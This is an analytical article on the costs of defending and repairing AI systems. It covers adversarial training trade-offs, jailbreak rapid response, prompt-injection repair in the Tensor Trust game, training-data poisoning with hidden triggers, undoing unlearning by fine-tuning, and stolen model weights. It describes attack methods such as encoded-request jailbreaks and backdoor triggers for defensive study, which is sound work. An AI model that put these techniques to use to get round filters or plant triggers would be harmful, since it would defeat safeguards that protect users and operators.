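If an attempt costs 5 cents and success is worth $10, an attacker with no penalty needs to succeed only once in 200 tries to break even. If each failure also costs $2 in banned accounts, the attacker needs a success rate of about 17%. Samsinger and colleagues thought that penalties were usually negligible, because few of these attacks were punished, and that the rewards far exceeded the cost of an attempt. If so, a rational attacker would attack whichever model the defender chose and alter every input they control.

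In that case the defender faces the maximum possible share of hostile inputs and only has to compare it with the break-even share, *a*/(*a* + *b*). For one well-known method of adversarial training, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the break-even share was about 17%. For a later method with several settings, the break-even share was about 10%. A mild setting was best when between 10% and 30% of inputs were hostile, a stronger one was best above 30%, and two others were never best. Samsinger and colleagues suggested that attackers might realistically control as little as 1% of inputs. If so, the defender should use the ordinary model even though the attacker always attacks.

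The outcome is different if penalties are high enough that attacking the ordinary model is worthwhile but attacking the hardened one isn't. If the defender always used the hardened model, attackers would give up, and the defender would lose accuracy with no benefit. But if the defender switched back, the attackers would return. As long as attackers control enough inputs, the only stable outcome is for both sides to randomise, with just enough attacks to keep the hostile share at the break-even level. In the example with *a* = 10 and *b* = 50, that is one input in six. Samsinger and colleagues doubted that this balance would last in practice, since a small change by either side destroys it.

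The same group later solved a larger game by computer for a wide range of costs and rewards, in *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues, 2024). They found that cheap attacks, which researchers had dismissed as practically irrelevant, can be a sensible choice for an attacker. One such attack uses a single pattern that fools a model on many different inputs, so the attacker doesn't have to compute a new one each time. They also found that a rational defender would try to hide as much of the system as possible, partly because hiding it doesn't reduce accuracy for honest users.

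### The case against robust models

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) took the argument furthest in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They argue that, for now, most organisations shouldn't build *robust* models, meaning models that are hard to fool. They assume that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds, and their formula treats the robust model as equally accurate on hostile and honest inputs. If all errors cost the same, the robust model breaks even when the accuracy it loses equals the ordinary model's accuracy times the share of inputs that are hostile. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are hostile, the robust version must be at least 94.05% accurate, a loss of no more than 0.95 percentage points. The methods that Samsinger and colleagues examined lost more than five points.

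Both assumptions favour the robust model, which makes the result more persuasive, and including training costs strengthens it further. Raff and colleagues estimate that making a model robust can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. Suppose this adds $1 million to the cost of a model that makes 100 million predictions, or one cent per prediction. Even if the robust model lost only half a point of accuracy in the example above, an average error would have to cost more than $2.22 for the model to be worth building.

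Raff and colleagues also argue that ordinary security measures can often provide the needed protection at lower cost. The version they presented at AIES, a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, lists several. An organisation can attach a cryptographic signature to each training example and its label to reveal later tampering. It can also require a credit card before anyone uses the model, retrain regularly so that old attacks stop working, and have people check a random sample of predictions.

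Raff and colleagues tested this advice on eight published cases. In one, fraudsters used stolen photographs and faked video to pass a face-recognition check at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million. Asking people to register in person and giving them a cryptographic key would have been a better safeguard than a more robust face recogniser. The antivirus product Cylance was an exception, and they considered a more robust model one of the few workable remedies because anyone could buy the product and take it apart. Researchers had found text in it that marked files as safe, and adding that text to malware got the malware past the detector.

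They called copying a model through its answers unrealistic because building one's own model would be easier. Some companies have since tried such copying in distillation campaigns against Claude. This only slightly weakens their main conclusion, since an attacker can still copy a model that is hard to fool.

Raff and colleagues recommend a procedure only for governments and their suppliers, companies whose models other businesses build into products, and organisations such as banks that offer attackers a large reward. Managers first list every system that uses machine learning and the attacks it might plausibly face. They then make the riskiest models more robust, ideally with defences designed for the particular task, which tend to be stronger and cheaper than general ones. They also change the surrounding process wherever that reduces the risk. For example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned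 directly from Twitter users, who taught it to write racist messages. A person could have reviewed new data before Tay learned from it, at little cost.

The random checks in this procedure could estimate the share of inputs that are attacks, which the break-even rule needs. If the break-even share is one in six, checking 17 inputs and finding no attack is enough to be 95% confident that the true share is lower. If hostile errors do a thousand times as much harm, the break-even share falls to 1 in 5,001, and the defender needs about 15,000 clean inputs for the same confidence. Checking therefore requires fewer inputs where attacks do less harm, and it measures only the attacks that people are making now.

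### What happens when attackers respond

The share of inputs that are hostile depends partly on the defence, so models should be compared under the attacks each would actually attract. Suppose an ordinary model gets 95% of honest inputs right and 5% of hostile ones, while a hardened model gets 85% and 55%. Attackers leave the hardened model mostly alone, so only 1% of its inputs are hostile, and its overall accuracy is 84.7%. At the same hostile share, the ordinary model would score 94.1%, more than nine points higher. But if the defence were removed and attackers found out, the hostile share might rise to 30%, and accuracy would drop to 68%.

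*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also invests to the Gordon–Loeb model. The best level of defence spending can then be as high as the entire potential loss, far above the original model's limit of 37% of the expected loss. For a broad range of systems, defenders who follow the original model invest too little. Studying deterrence when attackers choose their effort after seeing the defence requires a different kind of game.

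This response is limited because attackers can't always send enough inputs. If a chatbot gets a million honest requests a day, attackers would have to send another 200,000 to make up a sixth of its traffic. At 5 cents each, that would cost $10,000 a day. Samsinger and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds fairly well for a defence against minor misuse. But when errors on hostile requests are a thousand times as costly, attackers can pass the break-even share with only 200 requests a day, which cost $10.

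### Rare catastrophes

Gordon and Loeb explicitly excluded catastrophic losses. They assumed that the firm is *risk-neutral*, meaning that it cares only about the average loss, so it treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $10 billion the same as a certain loss of $1 million. Most people would pay more to avoid the $10 billion risk, and Gordon and Loeb noted that a firm that dislikes risk should spend more than their formula recommends.

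Bankruptcy, by contrast, reduces the firm's incentive to spend, because a firm worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, however much damage it causes. Its expected loss from the same disaster is 1/10,000 of $1 billion, or $100,000. With the values of α and β used above, the firm does best to spend nothing. Society can therefore have a strong reason to want a defence against a rare catastrophe even when the firm has no financial reason to buy one.

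Averages are also hard to estimate for events that have never happened. *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks* (Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues, 2026) simulates many possible outcomes from ranges of likelihood and damage, which produces a distribution of losses rather than a single figure. A manager can then see how bad the worst 1% of years might be. The distribution is only as reliable as those ranges, which are mostly expert guesses for the misuse of advanced AI.

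### Harm that falls on other people

Even for ordinary losses, the best choice of defences for a provider may not be the best for society. When someone uses a jailbroken model to commit fraud, the victims bear most of the loss, though the provider may suffer bad publicity or a lawsuit. But if someone steals the model, the provider itself loses much of the model's value, so it has good reason to prevent the theft.

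Suppose the attacks that would lose the provider in the earlier example an expected $1 million also do $9 million of harm to outsiders. The provider still prefers to spend $216,000 on defence, which leaves $3.16 million of expected harm in total. Counting everyone's losses, it would be best to spend $900,000, which would leave $1 million. The extra $684,000 would prevent more than $2.1 million of harm. But the provider would then bear $900,000 in spending and $100,000 in expected losses, the same $1 million total it would face with no defence.

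*Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) proves that counting harm to outsiders raises the best level of security spending by at most 37% of that harm. In the example, the increase is less than 8% of the harm. The result limits how much extra spending society should ask of a firm, but the gap between the firm's best spending and society's can still be large when the harm to outsiders is many times the firm's own loss.

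Liability can close part of the gap. If courts made the provider pay for half of the outside harm, it would spend about $642,000. In *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, Farrow and Szanton (2016) examined legal cases to estimate how much of this harm firms actually pay for. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) argues that some kinds of attack on machine learning are more likely to create liability than others. It also recommends that developers design systems to preserve evidence of attacks, which would help because a victim who can't show what happened can't easily make anyone pay.

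Security spending can also help or harm people who have no dealings with the provider. Lelarge modelled networks in which one infected computer can infect others. Each owner's protection benefits everyone else, so owners who consider only their own losses spend too little. An AI provider's defences can instead harm others if blocked attackers switch to another provider. If 90% of the prevented outside harm reappeared elsewhere, the best spending for society in the example would fall from $900,000 to about $336,000, which is still more than the provider would choose. A rule requiring every comparable model to be hardened at once would achieve far more than the same spending by one company.

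## How quickly and cheaply can an AI system recover?

Even a well-chosen defence sometimes fails, and the damage then depends on how the defender responds. Recovery starts with *detection*, when the defender finds out that an attack has worked. *Containment* limits the harm in the meantime, for example by suspending an account or switching off a feature. *Repair* removes the weakness. *Verification* checks that the repair works and has caused no new problems, and *restoration* returns the system and its data to a state the owner can trust.

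The total cost of a failure is the cost of these steps plus the harm done during the exposure time:

total cost = cost of the five steps + harm per day × days of exposure

Suppose a jailbreak does $2,000 of harm a day. Staff take ten days to notice it and two more to repair and test the system, and the work costs $5,000. The total cost is $5,000 + 12 × $2,000 = $29,000. Halving the repair time would save $2,000, while halving the detection time would save $10,000. Switching off the affected feature as soon as staff noticed the jailbreak would prevent the last $4,000 of harm, but it makes sense only if the feature earns less than $2,000 a day.

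The formula works best when harm builds up steadily and stops once the owner fixes the weakness. That is roughly true of jailbreaks, less true of prompt injection and data poisoning, and not true at all of stolen weights.

### Jailbreaks

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) suggested that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each family after seeing only a few examples. Much research on jailbreaks has instead looked for a fixed defence that resists all of them.

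Their method uses a language model to generate variants of observed jailbreaks. The model reads one jailbreak, summarises its strategy and writes a similar prompt for a different harmful request. For each strategy, the team made 1,000 attempts to generate variants. They then retrained a filter that reads users' requests, using the observed jailbreaks, the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.

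They tested the method with six known jailbreak strategies and three language models. For each strategy, they tested the retrained filter on new attacks of the kind it was trained on and on a variant left out of the training. In one strategy, for example, the attacker encodes the request. The training examples used a Caesar cipher or the numbers that computers use to represent letters, and the left-out variant used Morse code.

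After retraining on a single example of each strategy, the filter cut the success rate of the familiar attacks by 99.6% and of the unseen variants by 93.6%. A familiar attack that had worked 60% of the time would then work about 0.2% of the time, and an unseen variant with the same starting rate would work about 3.8% of the time. A persistent attacker using such a variant would still succeed about once in 26 attempts.

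Without the generated variants, attacks on the retrained filter succeeded 12% of the time across both groups, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. Peng and colleagues also had a model write search patterns that match the text of known jailbreaks. These patterns worked well on familiar attacks but much less well on unseen variants.

All five methods the researchers compared made the system refuse more harmless prompts. The retrained filter had the smallest increase, which they describe as minimal. The harmless prompts in the training data came from the same collection of real conversations as the test prompts, which they acknowledge probably helped. A company whose users write differently could see a larger increase.

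The experiment also starts after detection, and assumes that the owner can recognise a harmful answer soon after sending it. The unseen variants came from a fixed list rather than from attackers trying to beat the new filter. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who know the method may find ways to exploit it, and that rapid response might be inadequate on its own when a single answer can do substantial harm.

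### Repairing a filter in commercial use

Later researchers tried to automate detection as well. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that flags prompts unlike those in its training data, then learns from the flagged prompts. The filter needed between 2 and 38 updates (median 2) to reach its best performance against a new type of jailbreak. These counts leave out the time needed to collect examples and test the result, so they don't show how long the repair takes.

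*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how long it takes to update a filter that the Chinese company Sangfor sells to businesses. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting examples. Language models then take about five hours to write some 4,000 training examples and three hours to check and select them. Retraining takes six hours on eight H100 processors, which brings the total to 16 hours. Difficult cases need a second stage of training, which adds eight hours. Sangfor's earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

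A repair costs about $312, or $568 with the second stage, at hourly rates of $4 per processor and $60 for staff. These figures exclude the price of the commercial models that generate the examples.

Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The system failed on it twice, and staff took over.

To verify each new filter, Sangfor gives it a score out of 100, which missed attacks and false alarms both lower. The filter has to score at least 95 on the new threat, and its score on any earlier threat can't fall by more than 5 points. The company also trains every version from the same base model instead of modifying the last one, so it can discard a bad update and keep the previous version.

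A repair can even reduce false refusals. Sangfor's original filter wrongly flagged 67% of harmless prompts in a role-play test, apparently because it had learned to associate the style with harm. After retraining on harmful and harmless examples in that style, it wrongly flagged 1.7%.

Ming and colleagues also found that AdaptiveGuard scored only 19 out of 100 on a new category of political misinformation, while Sangfor's filter scored 99. The misinformation looked like ordinary text, so it never triggered AdaptiveGuard's detector, and AdaptiveGuard never learned from it.

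Sangfor's detection is slower than its repairs. It learns of new threats from customers, internal testing and published research. It also searches its traffic for clusters of unusual conversations, but sends a cluster to staff only once it reaches 30 conversations. If a new kind of request arrives three times a day, ten days pass before anyone looks at it. A 24-hour repair then accounts for only about a tenth of the exposure time, so a faster repair would shorten the exposure only slightly.

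Sangfor employs some of the paper's authors, and much of the test data comes from its customers' traffic. The results are still useful evidence that a company can repair a filter within a day, at least for single questions and short exchanges. The system doesn't yet handle attacks spread over a longer conversation.

### Prompt injection

In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied how people repair defences against prompt injection. They used records from Tensor Trust, an online game that ran on 2023 language models. Each player writes instructions telling a model to say "access granted" only to someone who enters a secret code. Other players try to trick the model into saying it without the code. A successful attacker takes 5% or 10% of the victim's virtual money, and the game locks the account for up to an hour, which is a simple form of containment. Players can read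 the full text of every attack on their account.

Owners returned to the game within a week after only 27% of the 12,531 breaches in the study. When they did return, they changed their defence within an hour of the breach in 32% of cases and within a week in 78%. These changes within a week followed 2,688 breaches, with a median delay of 2.9 hours.

Chen and colleagues then looked at later attacks from the same family, meaning near-copies of the text that had caused the breach:

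| Later attacks | Success before the change | Success after the change | Success against other players in the same two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, all breaches followed by a change | 52% | 22% | 25%, then 26% |
| Same family, only breaches with later attacks both before and after the change | 54% | 24% | 30%, then 28% |

The figures in the first row come from different sets of breaches, 309 before the change and 1,243 after it. The second row follows the same 218 breaches throughout and shows nearly the same fall. In a stricter comparison of 203 breaches, success fell by 24.5 percentage points more for the player who changed the defence than for other players (95% confidence interval 13.3 to 36.2).

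These data can't prove that the changes caused the whole fall, because players chose whether to change their defences and attackers chose whether to come back. An attack that has just worked may also have been lucky, and would then tend to do worse next time anyway. But when players didn't change their defences, later attacks from the same family still succeeded 55% of the time, so luck probably doesn't explain most of the fall.

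Players were also only 3.3 percentage points more likely to change their defences within a day of a breach than within a day of a failed attack. Many players were evidently revising their defences all the time, so some of the changes may not have been direct responses to the breach.

The study gives fairly good evidence that rewriting a defence helps against attacks similar to the last one. It doesn't show how much a company would gain by repairing a modern email assistant, which has other safeguards and faces attackers who want real money. Repairs can also be incomplete, since the exact text that had caused the breach still worked 36% of the time after the change, down from 86%. Among owners who returned within a week, only 42% tried the attack family on their own defence.

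Giving victims the full text of attacks also had a drawback, because some victims reused the attacks. Of the attacks that had beaten them, players used 10% against somebody else within a week, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks they had not received. Chen and colleagues suggest trying reports that describe the technique without the full text. A company that shares details of an attack to help others repair their systems must also choose how much to include.

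Changing the defence didn't return the stolen money, and fixing a real agent doesn't undo the harm already done either. Suppose a malicious email makes an assistant send 300 customer records to a stranger, and the owner fixes the weakness an hour later. The fix protects the remaining records, but the stranger still has the 300 that were sent.

Some actions are easier to reverse than others. The owner can restore a deleted file from a backup. The owner can also replace a leaked password, which makes the stolen one useless, but cannot do the same for a leaked medical history. Some irreversible actions can be made reversible by delaying them. For instance, the owner can hold every message to a new address for ten minutes, which gives a person or a monitoring program time to cancel it but slows down legitimate work.

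### Poisoned training data

Poisoning is harder to repair because it changes the model itself, and the owner may not know which training examples were responsible. The owner can restore a version saved before the poisoning (*rollback*), train a new model on cleaned data, or try to remove the planted behaviour with further training (*unlearning*).

Suppose a training run takes 100 days and costs $50 million, and poisoned documents enter the training data on day 80. An owner who saved a copy of the model at the end of day 79 can remove the documents and repeat the last 21 days for about $10.5 million. If the documents had entered on day 10, returning to an earlier copy would preserve only nine days of training. If they were spread through the whole run, the owner would have to start again and pay the full $50 million.

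Rollback and retraining help only if the owner keeps the poisoned documents out of the new training run. Those documents are harder to find when an attack needs fewer of them. In 2025, AISI concluded from work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute that poisoning may be easier than previously believed.

The owner doesn't need to identify every poisoned document with certainty. Suppose 300 poisoned documents are hidden among a billion, and a detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the harmless ones. Throwing away everything it flags would lose about a million harmless documents, a tiny part of the data, and leave only three poisoned ones. Such a detector is difficult to build when the poisoned documents look ordinary.

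Small models are much cheaper to clean. Sangfor could remove bad examples and retrain its filter from the base model in about six hours, for $192 in computing costs. But attackers could exploit fast repairs by submitting misleading examples in the hope that the next version learns from them. Ming and colleagues have a person confirm each threat, partly to make this harder.

Unlearning is attractive for large models because it can cost far less than retraining. Most of the evidence concerns dangerous knowledge that a developer wants a model to lose. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report in *DETER* that further training can rapidly undo unlearning applied after a model's main training. This suggests that unlearning often hides an ability without removing it.

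That evidence applies only indirectly to planted behaviour. An attacker who can only send queries to the repaired model can't retrain it to bring the behaviour back. The danger is greater if the owner releases the weights, or if later training on new data happens to revive the behaviour. An owner who knows that a model is poisoned should therefore use unlearning only to contain the problem while preparing a clean version, unless the possible harm is too small to justify the expense.

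Any of these repairs is also hard to verify, because the planted behaviour may appear only in response to a secret trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, the owner has 125 trillion possibilities to search. Clean test results are reassuring only if the owner already knows the trigger or has good reason to trust the new training data.

### Replacing a leaked classifier

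When someone steals a model, the owner still has the original and can keep the service running. But attacks that the thief practises on the stolen copy often work on the owner's replacement model too.

*Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) examined how image classifiers can recover after a model leaks. Its attacks succeeded 97% of the time against the leaked model and 87% of the time against a newly trained version. The paper proposed Neo, which combines a new version of the model with a filter for attacks designed on earlier versions.

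Neo first makes the versions slightly different by mixing unrelated pictures into each category of the training data and changing these pictures for every version. The pictures labelled "cat", for example, might include one kind of artificial image in the first version and another kind in the second. Both versions still recognise cats, but they react differently to unusual inputs.

The filter then measures how well an input fits its label on the new version and on each leaked version, using the model's *loss*, a number that is lower when the fit is better. An ordinary cat picture fits about equally well on all of them. An attack designed on a leaked version fits almost perfectly on that version but less well on the new one, so a large difference in loss suggests an attack. In one test, the difference stayed below 0.5 for ordinary pictures and averaged about 1.6 for attacks.

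Each further theft weakens the filter, because the attacker can design an input that works on all the stolen versions at once. After seven thefts, the average difference for attacks in that test fell to 0.6, and the share of attacks the filter caught fell from over 99% to 81%. Shan and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if at most 20% of attacks worked. By that standard, Neo could recover from between about 7 and 10 thefts, and the best existing alternatives from fewer than two. Attackers who knew how Neo worked usually reduced its number of successful recoveries by less than one, although the most effective attack in one test reduced it from 7.1 to 5.4.

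The new versions lost less than one percentage point of accuracy compared with an ordinary model. The filter is a bigger burden, because these results assume that it wrongly flags 5% of honest inputs. With no false alarms allowed, Neo could recover from only about four thefts. The filter also runs every input through all the leaked versions, so classifying a small picture took 35 milliseconds after seven thefts, up from 5.

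Recovering with Neo may still take far fewer resources than collecting new data. Neo reuses the original data and needs only another training run, whereas one set of skin images used in the tests took 20 years to assemble.

In *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024), Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues improved the method by choosing the added data carefully instead of at random, so that attacks on old versions are less likely to work on the next one. They report better protection than Neo, with or without its filter. Both methods assume that the owner notices the theft, and Neo also requires the owner to keep the full training data where the thief can't reach it.

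Neither method takes the stolen model away from the thief. This matters little if the thief only wanted to fool the owner's classifier, but much more for a language model, because the thief can use the copy's abilities directly.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The owner of a hosted chatbot can repair it for everyone at once, but can't patch a stolen copy. Developers also can't recall open models once they have released them, as the University of Oxford noted in announcing research on the problem. The owner can stop a second theft and publish a safer version, but can't force anyone to switch to it.

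Developers therefore have to add any protection before the weights leave their control. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) point out that refusal training and similar safeguards have rarely survived more than a few dozen steps of hostile *fine-tuning*, meaning further training on examples the attacker chooses. They instead removed dangerous biological material from the training data, so that the model never learned it. Their models, with 6.9 billion parameters, resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, but could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

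An attack that takes many steps can still be cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such attack would take about ten hours on an H200 processor and cost $50, assuming the attacker has suitable data and the skill to use it.

Maiwald and colleagues, including researchers at AISI, tested training-data filtering on models that learn patterns in proteins instead of human language. Scientists use these models to study and design proteins, and developers usually release the weights. The team trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and others on data without viral proteins.

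Filtering worked well at first. Larger models normally predict the effects of mutations on a protein better. For viral proteins, the filtered models gained only 36% as much from being larger as the unfiltered ones did, compared with 99% for other proteins.

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral data. Even the largest model regained its lost performance in predicting hidden parts of viral proteins for $47 to $79 of computing. Regaining its ability to predict the effects of mutations cost less.

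The cost of recovery rises with model size. Restoring a model with 650 million parameters cost about $14 to $15, and restoring one 4.6 times as large cost three to six times as much. If the cost kept growing in proportion to size, restoring a model 100 times larger than the biggest one tested would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000, which would deter some casual misuse but few determined groups. This forecast rests on weak evidence, since only two sizes were tested with one training run each, and chatbots may behave differently.

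The dollar figures also leave out the cost of finding the data. That is reasonable for viral proteins, which are mostly in public databases, but other dangerous information may be much harder to collect. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing some families of virus mainly affected the model's performance on those families, and that data on other families didn't easily make up for the loss. Restricting access to the most dangerous data could therefore protect a released model better than filtering alone. The tests measured scientific predictions, so they don't show how much a restored model would help someone cause harm.

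Developers may be able to make the missing knowledge harder to add. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical texts out of the training data and, throughout the model's main training, trained it to predict such texts badly. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the model's performance as with filtering alone. If the same ratio applied to the $50 attack, it would cost about $1,000. That is a real improvement, but the attacker pays only once and can then share the modified weights with anyone.

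The table uses times and costs from these studies where available. The dollar figures for repairing or retraining a filter are estimates based on the hours Sangfor reported.

| Failure | Repair | Time | Cost | What the owner can't restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Retrain the filter on variants of the attack | 16–24 hours, starting when staff confirm the threat | About $310–$570, plus any extra false refusals | Harmful answers that attackers already have |
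| Prompt injection | Change the agent's instructions or permissions | Median of 2.9 hours in the game, among players who made a change within a week | Mostly staff time | Privacy of leaked data; messages already sent |
| Poisoned filter | Remove the bad examples and retrain | About 6 hours once staff have found them | About $190 in computing | Wrong decisions that people have already acted on |
| Poisoned large model | Roll back or retrain on cleaned data | Potentially weeks or months | Up to the full cost of training | Wrong answers that people have already acted on |
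| Leaked image classifier | Deploy a new version with a filter for old attacks | One training run | 5% false alarms, and slower answers after each theft | Secrecy of the stolen version |
| Stolen or released language model | None for copies already taken | No end to the exposure | No sum buys the copies back | Control over who uses the model and how |

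## How do prevention and repair together deter an attacker?

Quick recovery limits the harm an attack does and gives the attacker less time to profit. A defender can therefore discourage attacks both by finding weaknesses before attackers do and by closing them quickly once attackers are using them. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out how these two methods combine and how much of each is worth buying. In a *Stackelberg* game, one side (here, the defender) commits first, and the other responds after seeing the commitment.

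### The race to find a weakness

The model follows a single weakness that neither side has found yet. The defender chooses a discovery rate *m* and a repair rate μ. If *m* is 2 per week, the defender takes half a week on average to find and remove the weakness. If μ is 2 per week, a compromise lasts half a week on average. The compromise starts when the attacker gets in, so μ covers both noticing the attack and fixing the weakness.

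The attacker then chooses how much effort *a* to put into searching. Each unit of effort costs *c*, paid in advance, and adds *r* to the rate at which the attacker finds the weakness. The attacker earns *v* per week from using the weakness until the defender closes it, but earns nothing if the defender finds it first.

The attacker searches at rate *ra* and the defender at rate *m*, so the attacker wins the race with probability

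*p* = *ra*/(*ra* + *m*)

A win is worth *v*/μ on average, which makes the expected profit

(*v*/μ) × *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) − *ca*

Each unit of effort raises the chance of winning by less than the one before. The attacker should stop when the next unit would bring in exactly what it costs:

*vrm*/(μ(*ra* + *m*)²) = *c*

Solving for *a* gives the attacker's best response:

*a* = (√(*vrm*/(*c*μ)) − *m*)/*r*

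If this is zero or negative, the attacker does best not to search. The condition for that is easiest to see from the first unit of effort, which is the most productive. It raises the chance of winning by about *r*/*m*, and a win is worth *v*/μ, so searching never pays if *vr*/(*m*μ) is no more than *c*. Deterrence therefore requires

*m*μ ≥ *vr*/*c*

Deterrence here depends only on the product of the defender's rates of finding weaknesses and making repairs. A defender who repairs half as fast can make up for it by finding weaknesses twice as fast.

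### A worked case

Let *v* be 4 and let *r*, *c*, *m* and μ all be 1. Majumdar and Chavan leave the units abstract, but this example uses weeks and thousands of dollars. The attacker's best effort is √4 − 1 = 1, which wins the race half the time and earns an average profit of 4 × 0.5 − 1 = 1, or $1,000. Expected exposure, the chance of a compromise times its average length, is half a week.

| Defence | Attacker's effort | Chance of compromise | Average length of a compromise (weeks) | Expected exposure (weeks) |
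|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rates | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Discovery doubled | 0.83 | 0.29 | 1.0 | 0.29 |
| Repair doubled | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Both doubled | 0 | 0 | None occur | 0 |

Doubling the discovery rate or the repair rate makes compromises equally rare. Faster repair does this by reducing what the attacker gains from a compromise, so the attacker doesn't search as hard. It also halves the length of the compromises that still occur, so doubling repair leaves half as much exposure as doubling discovery.

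A better defence can make attackers try harder. If *m* were 0.25, the attacker would choose an effort of 0.75 and win three races in four. Raising *m* to 1 increases the effort to 1, because the attacker has to hurry, but the attacker then wins only half the races. Effort peaks when the two sides are equally likely to win, and the attacker then spends a quarter of what a compromise is worth. More attempts after an upgrade therefore don't necessarily mean that the upgrade failed.

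The attacker's effort rises and then falls in the same way in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, where the attacker makes repeated independent attempts and spends at most 37% of the prize. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, finds a similar pattern for a different reason. Attackers in that model use AI to wear down whatever defences are in place, so a larger defence gives them more to wear down. Majumdar and Chavan's attacker can't reduce *m* or μ, so if Bono is right, their model understates the cost of deterrence. Bono also notes that defenders who attack their own systems with AI still have to turn each finding into a change that doesn't break anything, so finding weaknesses faster may raise *m* less than it seems to.

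### What deterrence costs

Suppose that raising the discovery rate by 1 costs κ and raising the repair rate by 1 costs η. Write θ for *vr*/*c*, the product the defender has to reach. If neither rate is already above the level it needs, the cheapest way to reach θ is to choose

*m* = √(ηθ/κ) and μ = √(κθ/η)

At these rates κ*m* equals ημ, so the defender puts the same total value into discovery and repair, counting what it already has. With κ = 0.6, η = 1.2 and the starting rates above, θ is 4. Raising discovery alone to 4 would cost 1.8 and raising repair alone to 4 would cost 3.6, but raising discovery to 2.83 and repair to 1.41 would cost 1.59. If one rate is very expensive to improve, the defender should raise only the other.

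Whether deterrence is worth paying for depends on the defender's loss *L* for each week of exposure. With *L* = 8, doing nothing costs 8 × 0.5 = 4, so the defender gains by paying 1.59 to end the attacks. If discovery costs 1.5 and repair costs 2, however, deterrence costs 3.43, and the defender does better to spend 1.40 on rates of 1.09 and 1.63. One race in three then ends in a compromise, with an expected loss of 1.63, which brings the total to 3.03. Like the firm in Gordon and Loeb's model, this defender stops spending while some risk remains.

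In this example, full deterrence is the best choice only if κ is at most 1 or η is at most 0.25. The limit on κ is *Lc*/(2*vr*), so deterrence is harder to justify when attackers value the target more. The defender should buy nothing if κ is at least 2 and η is at least 6. These last two limits differ because, at the starting rates, a small increase in repair prevents three times as much loss as an equal increase in discovery.

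Cheaper repair doesn't always make compromises rarer. As long as the defender is paying to improve both rates and attacks continue, the chance of compromise under the best plan is

*p* = 1 − *L*/(2κθ)

which doesn't depend on η. With κ = 1.5, suppose the price of repair falls from 4 to 2. The best repair rate rises from 1.15 to 1.63, and the defender saves money by cutting discovery from 1.54 to 1.09. The attacker still wins one race in three, but the average compromise shrinks from 0.87 weeks to 0.61. Anyone who judged this defender by the number of incidents would see no improvement.

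### When attacks are cheap

Majumdar and Chavan varied the cost of the attacker's effort while holding κ at 0.6 and η at 1.2. They compared a defender who could improve both rates with one whose repair rate was stuck at 1. The total costs below include remaining losses:

| Cost of effort (*c*) | Best discovery rate | Best repair rate | Chance of compromise | Expected exposure | Total cost | Total cost with repair stuck at 1 |
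|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1.00 | 2.40 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 4.10 | 6.57 |
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 2.30 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 3.71 | 5.73 |
| 0.6 | 3.65 | 1.83 | 0 | 0 | 2.58 | 3.40 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When attacks cost the least, the defender should spend everything on repair. Extra discovery is almost useless because, without faster repair, the best plan has a total cost of 6.57, compared with 6.59 for buying nothing. Spending on repair lowers the total cost to 4.10, although the attacker still wins 73% of races.

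Spending on discovery becomes worthwhile as attacks get more expensive, because the attacker is then closer to giving up. Once *c* reaches 4, the starting rates alone deter the attacker.

### Many weaknesses

Majumdar and Chavan also ask when testing and repair will eventually remove all of an AI model's weaknesses. They consider *N* possible attacks and assume that each round of testing finds any attack that still works with probability at least ε. The defender repairs whatever testing finds, and later updates never undo a repair. A given attack then survives *t* rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^*t*, so the probability that any attack survives is at most *N*(1 − ε)^*t*. This bound falls towards zero as *t* grows, so the defender is certain to finish eventually. Majumdar and Chavan checked the proof by computer, using the Lean language.

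Finishing can take a long time. Suppose there are 100 attacks and each round turns up one at random, whether or not the defender has already repaired it. When *k* attacks remain, the average wait for the next useful find is 100/*k* rounds, and the whole job takes

100 × (1/100 + 1/99 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 519 rounds

The last ten attacks account for 293 of those rounds, because by then most tests turn up something the defender has already repaired.

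Now suppose the attacks form ten families of ten, and one repair closes a whole family. The average drops to 10 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1) ≈ 29 rounds. Even if half the repairs fail without doing damage, the average is about 59 rounds. It can be much higher if one family is rare. If testers meet that family only once in 1,000 rounds, they will wait 1,000 rounds on average for it alone.

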